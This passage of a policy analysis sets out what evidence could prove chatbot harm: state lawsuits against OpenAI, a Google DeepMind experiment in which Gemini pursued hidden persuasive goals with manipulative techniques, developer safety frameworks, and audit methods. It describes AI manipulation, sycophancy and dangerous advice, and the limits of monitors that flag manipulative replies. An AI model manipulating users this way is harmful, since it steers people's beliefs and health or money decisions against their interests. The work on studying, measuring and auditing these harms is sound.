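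The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The suits allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI sought to manipulate users and make them dependent.

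For the deception claims, the states don't have to show that ChatGPT caused each of these harms. A transcript containing dangerous advice counts against a claim of safety whether or not the user followed the advice. But a few shocking transcripts can't show how often such replies occur, and no chatbot is perfectly safe. A random sample of conversations, or the company's own test results, would be much better evidence. The states could also run a randomized survey in which one group sees OpenAI's safety claims and another sees the same material without them. If the first group were more willing than the second to trust ChatGPT with a medical question, that would show the claims mattered.

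Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. Chat logs can show how ChatGPT presents itself, but not what reasonable users believe about it. Many people know that a program can write "I'm sorry" without feeling sorry. To test the allegation, researchers could randomly assign people to versions with and without this language and ask them what they think they are talking to.

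### Unfairness and the FTC's study

A claim of unfairness requires more evidence of harm. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida's complaint cites a similar test, along with a broader one that covers immoral or unethical practices that offend public policy. The complaint lists practices such as failing to warn users, omitting age checks and including features that promote compulsive use.

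The states therefore need evidence of something like general causation, but not specific causation. Any harm ChatGPT prevents may count as a benefit here, and OpenAI could try to count all of ChatGPT's other benefits too. The states' best reply is that they are challenging the lack of a safeguard, and that users would keep nearly all of those benefits if OpenAI added it. An experiment comparing ChatGPT with and without the safeguard would test that reply directly.

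Whether users could have avoided the harm also depends partly on how they behave. OpenAI could argue that anyone can check an answer with a doctor. If Nora didn't check, a company would call that her own choice, while a regulator might see it as a sign of how much she trusted the chatbot. Evidence on how often users check such answers, and whether a warning makes them do so, would be more useful than either argument.

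Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Internal studies could therefore help prove knowledge as well as harm. The state also wants damages and restitution, which would require more evidence of what consumers lost. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also alleges public nuisance and a breach of OpenAI's duty of care, so meeting the lower threshold for deception won't decide the whole case.

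A federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). Similar claims are before courts in nine states, so judges could reach different conclusions from much the same evidence.

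The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. It did not have to prove that chatbots had caused harm before sending the orders. The answers could show whether the companies have measured what young users do after a conversation or only how long they keep chatting.

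### Evidence that would meet each threshold

No regulator has published a list of acceptable methods, so the table gives a judgement about what should be enough.

| Threshold | Evidence that should meet it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban: plausible link from a technique to an impaired decision and significant harm | Random assignment to versions with and without the technique, measuring understanding as well as acts, plus logs showing the technique in ordinary use | A trial showing only that a chatbot persuades people |
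| Report of a death under Article 73: suspicion of a link | A transcript and timeline that give a specific reason for suspicion | The mere fact that the person had once used the system |
| Report of other serious harm under Article 73: reasonable likelihood of a link | A transcript and timeline checked against rival explanations, with reruns to identify a malfunction | A harmful reply that the user probably never saw |
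| US deception: a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | A randomized survey about the claim, plus a random sample of chats or internal tests showing that it is false | Proof that a chatbot harmed someone, with no misleading claim or omission |
| US unfairness: likely substantial injury, not avoidable or outweighed | An experiment with a safeguard inside the product, supported by panels or natural experiments | Selected transcripts with no information on how common the harm is |
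| FTC information order | None needed | Not applicable |

For the most serious harms, an authority will usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. An experiment in a chatbot might show that a missing safeguard makes more patients stop their blood pressure tablets, while existing medical trials show that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes. Together, these findings could establish that the missing safeguard is likely to cause strokes, even without a count of actual cases. Any estimate of the number of strokes would still be rough, because patients who stop on a chatbot's advice may have milder illness than the patients in those trials, or may start again after a few weeks.

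## What safety auditors should ask for

A safety auditor examines a company's AI models and procedures, often before anyone has complained or come to harm. The auditor needs to know whether a model could lead large numbers of people to do something harmful, and whether the company would notice if it did. To answer both questions, the auditor needs evidence about what people do, but many tests of AI models measure only what the models write.

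### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) measured both. It reports nine experiments that tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first rated a choice, such as which of two supplements they preferred, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to read static cards and the rest to chat with the model for at least five exchanges. In every group, the information favoured one side. For example, the supplement cards gave three good reviews of one product and three bad reviews of the other. In the chats, the model had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. The researchers instructed it not to deceive or make things up with half of the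 people who chatted, and to use specific manipulative techniques with the other half.

Participants then rated the choice again and had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser and invest a further £1 in the mix of funds they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but didn't tell participants until afterwards.

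The table uses odds ratios to compare each version of the model with the cards. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. After talking with the model told to manipulate, 481 people agreed to sign the petition and 712 didn't, so the odds were 0.68. After the cards, 409 agreed and 809 didn't, so the odds were 0.51. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.34. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes 1.

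| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the original view more strongly | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Agreed to sign or to seek advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The biggest changes were in beliefs about investments. Among people who had leaned towards the other fund, 65 percent switched after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 35 percent after the cards. Behaviour changed much less. The share who invested their bonus rose from 52 to 62 percent, and requests for an adviser did not clearly rise. The rise in investing is also hard to interpret, because people invested in their own final mix of funds, which might not be the one the model argued for. Talking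 it over may simply have made them more confident.

The health results were weaker. The model told to manipulate got more people to switch supplements than the cards did (55 against 46 percent), but neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. The model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful on that subject. They also note that the health cards, written as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Since the odds ratios measure only what the conversation added to one-sided text, persuasive cards make the model look weaker. An auditor shouldn't conclude from these results that people are hard to influence about their health, especially since the choice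 was between two made-up supplements.

A result close to zero does not rule out an effect on many people. With the hidden goal alone, 9.9 percent of participants traded part of their bonus for a supplement, compared with 9.7 percent with the cards. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true increase could be as high as 2.7 points, or 27,000 people in every million. An auditor should ask how large an effect could have gone undetected in a company's trial, then multiply it by the number of users who have such conversations.

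Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves and their money, but their beliefs strengthened less often. These tests combined the conditions, so they compare how often people in each country acted, not how much the model changed what they did. Indian participants might have acted more often even without any AI. A company that offers a chatbot in India should measure its effect there against an Indian control group.

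### Why counting techniques is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between a model's manipulative propensity (how often it uses defined manipulative techniques) and its efficacy (how far its conversations change beliefs or behaviour). To measure propensity, they used a language model to check every reply in the policy experiments for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It flagged at least one technique in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when the tested model had only a hidden goal.

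Of the people who talked with the model that had the instruction, 40.3 percent agreed to sign the petition, compared with 38.8 percent of those who talked with the model that didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but given the margin of error it could be as large as 5.5 points. An auditor who looked only at the replies would miss this and conclude that the instruction made the model more than three times as manipulative. Across all three subjects, the instruction made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, all of which measured beliefs rather than behaviour.

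People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to change when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

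Auditing a model's outputs therefore can't replace measuring its effects on people. A model could pass the audit yet change behaviour with accurate but one-sided facts, or fail because of clumsy appeals to guilt that don't work. Counting manipulative techniques is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and doesn't expose anyone to the model. It can also provide evidence of the manipulative technique that a case under Article 5 of the AI Act needs. Akbulut and colleagues add that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

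The counts are also uncertain. On clear examples, the automated judge matched experts 94.8 percent of the time. On harder replies, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters was only 57.3 percent. People also disagreed about these replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captured something more stable than lay opinion, but 0.15 is very low. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably real, since the same judge scored both, but neither figure is precise. Auditors should ask for a judge's error rate on borderline replies as well as on easy ones.

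Simulated users can distort the counts further. When a language model played the participant, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of replies with the instruction and 22.3 percent with only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. In simulations where Gemini's only task was to help the person decide, the rate was 1.9 percent. This version most resembles Nora's chatbot, which had no hidden goal, but the experiments with real people left it out. Those experiments show what someone could do by misusing the model. To learn about ordinary use, an auditor should ask for a trial in which one group gets the product exactly as the company sells it.

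### What developers and the EU code promise

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected to result. Before releasing such a model, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

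The framework gives no figure for "substantially", so an auditor can't tell whether a rise from 35 to 65 percent in people switching funds would count. The threshold concerns harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model that has reached it, the company may also consider what other public models can do. If every company reasoned this way, each could release a manipulative model because the others already had. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the update overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement.

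OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, recounts that the most serious level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To be on the list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Harm that builds up over months of conversation isn't instantaneous, but some of it, such as a death, is irremediable.

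OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements and used alongside its Preparedness Framework, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, where many accounts may act together, but reading chats won't show whether users stopped taking their medicines. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so they don't cover a chatbot that harms people one at a time.

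The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of companies that follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks these companies must always assess. For these risks, the code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public framework has no such tier for manipulation, but it is only a summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may include one. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, also covers harmful manipulation.

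The code calls for tests of a model's effects as well as its capabilities. It also calls for outside evaluators to get free access, normally including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five is too few to judge how often a model manipulates people. If 8.8 percent of replies contain a manipulative technique, five random replies have a 63 percent chance of containing none. An auditor would need 33 random replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that contains such a technique.

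The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would usually not be among them.

Outside audits are becoming more common. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the voluntary White House accord. Auditors who only check whether a company followed its own framework will have little to test on manipulation if the framework sets no threshold for it. Auditors should agree with the company beforehand on what evidence it will provide.

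### A graded list of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that an auditor can demand, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Before release | After release | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts of manipulative techniques with fixed prompts and simulated users | Complaints, and chats flagged by software | That a problem exists |
| 2 | Counts in chats with volunteers, with people checking borderline replies | A random sample of ordinary chats, including unflagged ones | How often the problem occurs with real people |
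| 3 | A randomized trial that measures beliefs and intentions | Surveys that follow consenting users for months | Whether people's views or reported habits change, though the surveys can't rule out confounding |
| 4 | A randomized trial that measures behaviour, with separate results for each main subject and country | Random assignment to versions with and without a safeguard, measuring what users do outside the chat | Whether the model or safeguard changes what people do |

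Grade 2 is a reasonable minimum for any public chatbot. A company whose chatbot gives many people advice about health or money should provide grade 4 evidence, at least for mild outcomes such as whether a safeguard makes more patients call a pharmacist. The trial before release should include one group that uses the product as sold, one that uses a version instructed to manipulate, and one that uses no AI. After release, the company can produce grade 4 evidence only if it has logged which version each user received.

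Auditors can also run trials themselves. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to repeat its experiments, but cautioned that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. If the company runs the trials, the auditor should ask for a list of every trial it started, with the original plans, because the company could otherwise hand over only the trials with reassuring results.

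The auditor can test whether the company's monitoring would detect a problem by opening test accounts and staging 200 conversations like Nora's without warning the monitoring team. If the company's software flags only 60, it probably misses about 70 percent of similar chats. The auditor should also have people read a random sample of real chats that the software did not flag. Finding no problem in 1,000 of them is only partly reassuring, because the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 in every 10 million chats. A flag is of little use unless someone acts on it, so the auditor should ask who can change or withdraw the model and how long this took last time.

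### Investigating a single incident

When a user comes to harm, a court asks whether the chatbot caused it. An auditor also needs to know whether the same fault could harm other people and why the company didn't catch it sooner. OpenAI's framework promises that incident investigations will determine the root cause, scope and impact. An auditor should ask any company that makes such a promise for a written procedure, which should include these steps:

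1. Save the conversation, the model, its instructions and the monitoring records before anyone fixes the fault. The EU code warns that such information may already be lost by the time a company learns of an incident.
2. Rerun the conversation many times, using both the model involved and the version before it, to see whether an update made the harmful reply more common.
3. Search the logs for other users who received similar replies.
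4. Find out whether the monitoring software flagged the conversation, who saw the flag and what they did.
5. If the company had randomly assigned users to different versions, compare what they did afterwards.
6. Fix the fault, then repeat the tests.

Suppose the company reruns Nora's Friday evening conversation 100 times, and 90 of the replies don't mention a doctor or pharmacist. If the previous version of the model leaves this out only 20 times in 100, the update is probably responsible. Suppose the company also finds in its logs that 40,000 other users asked about stopping a medicine that month. If the new version failed about as often with them, roughly 36,000 people received a similar reply. The company has then found a serious fault, even if Nora would have stopped her tablets anyway.

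Rerunning the conversations after the fix will show whether the chatbot now refers people to a doctor or pharmacist, but not whether they go. If the company has to introduce the fix gradually, doing so in random order would help show whether people follow the referral.
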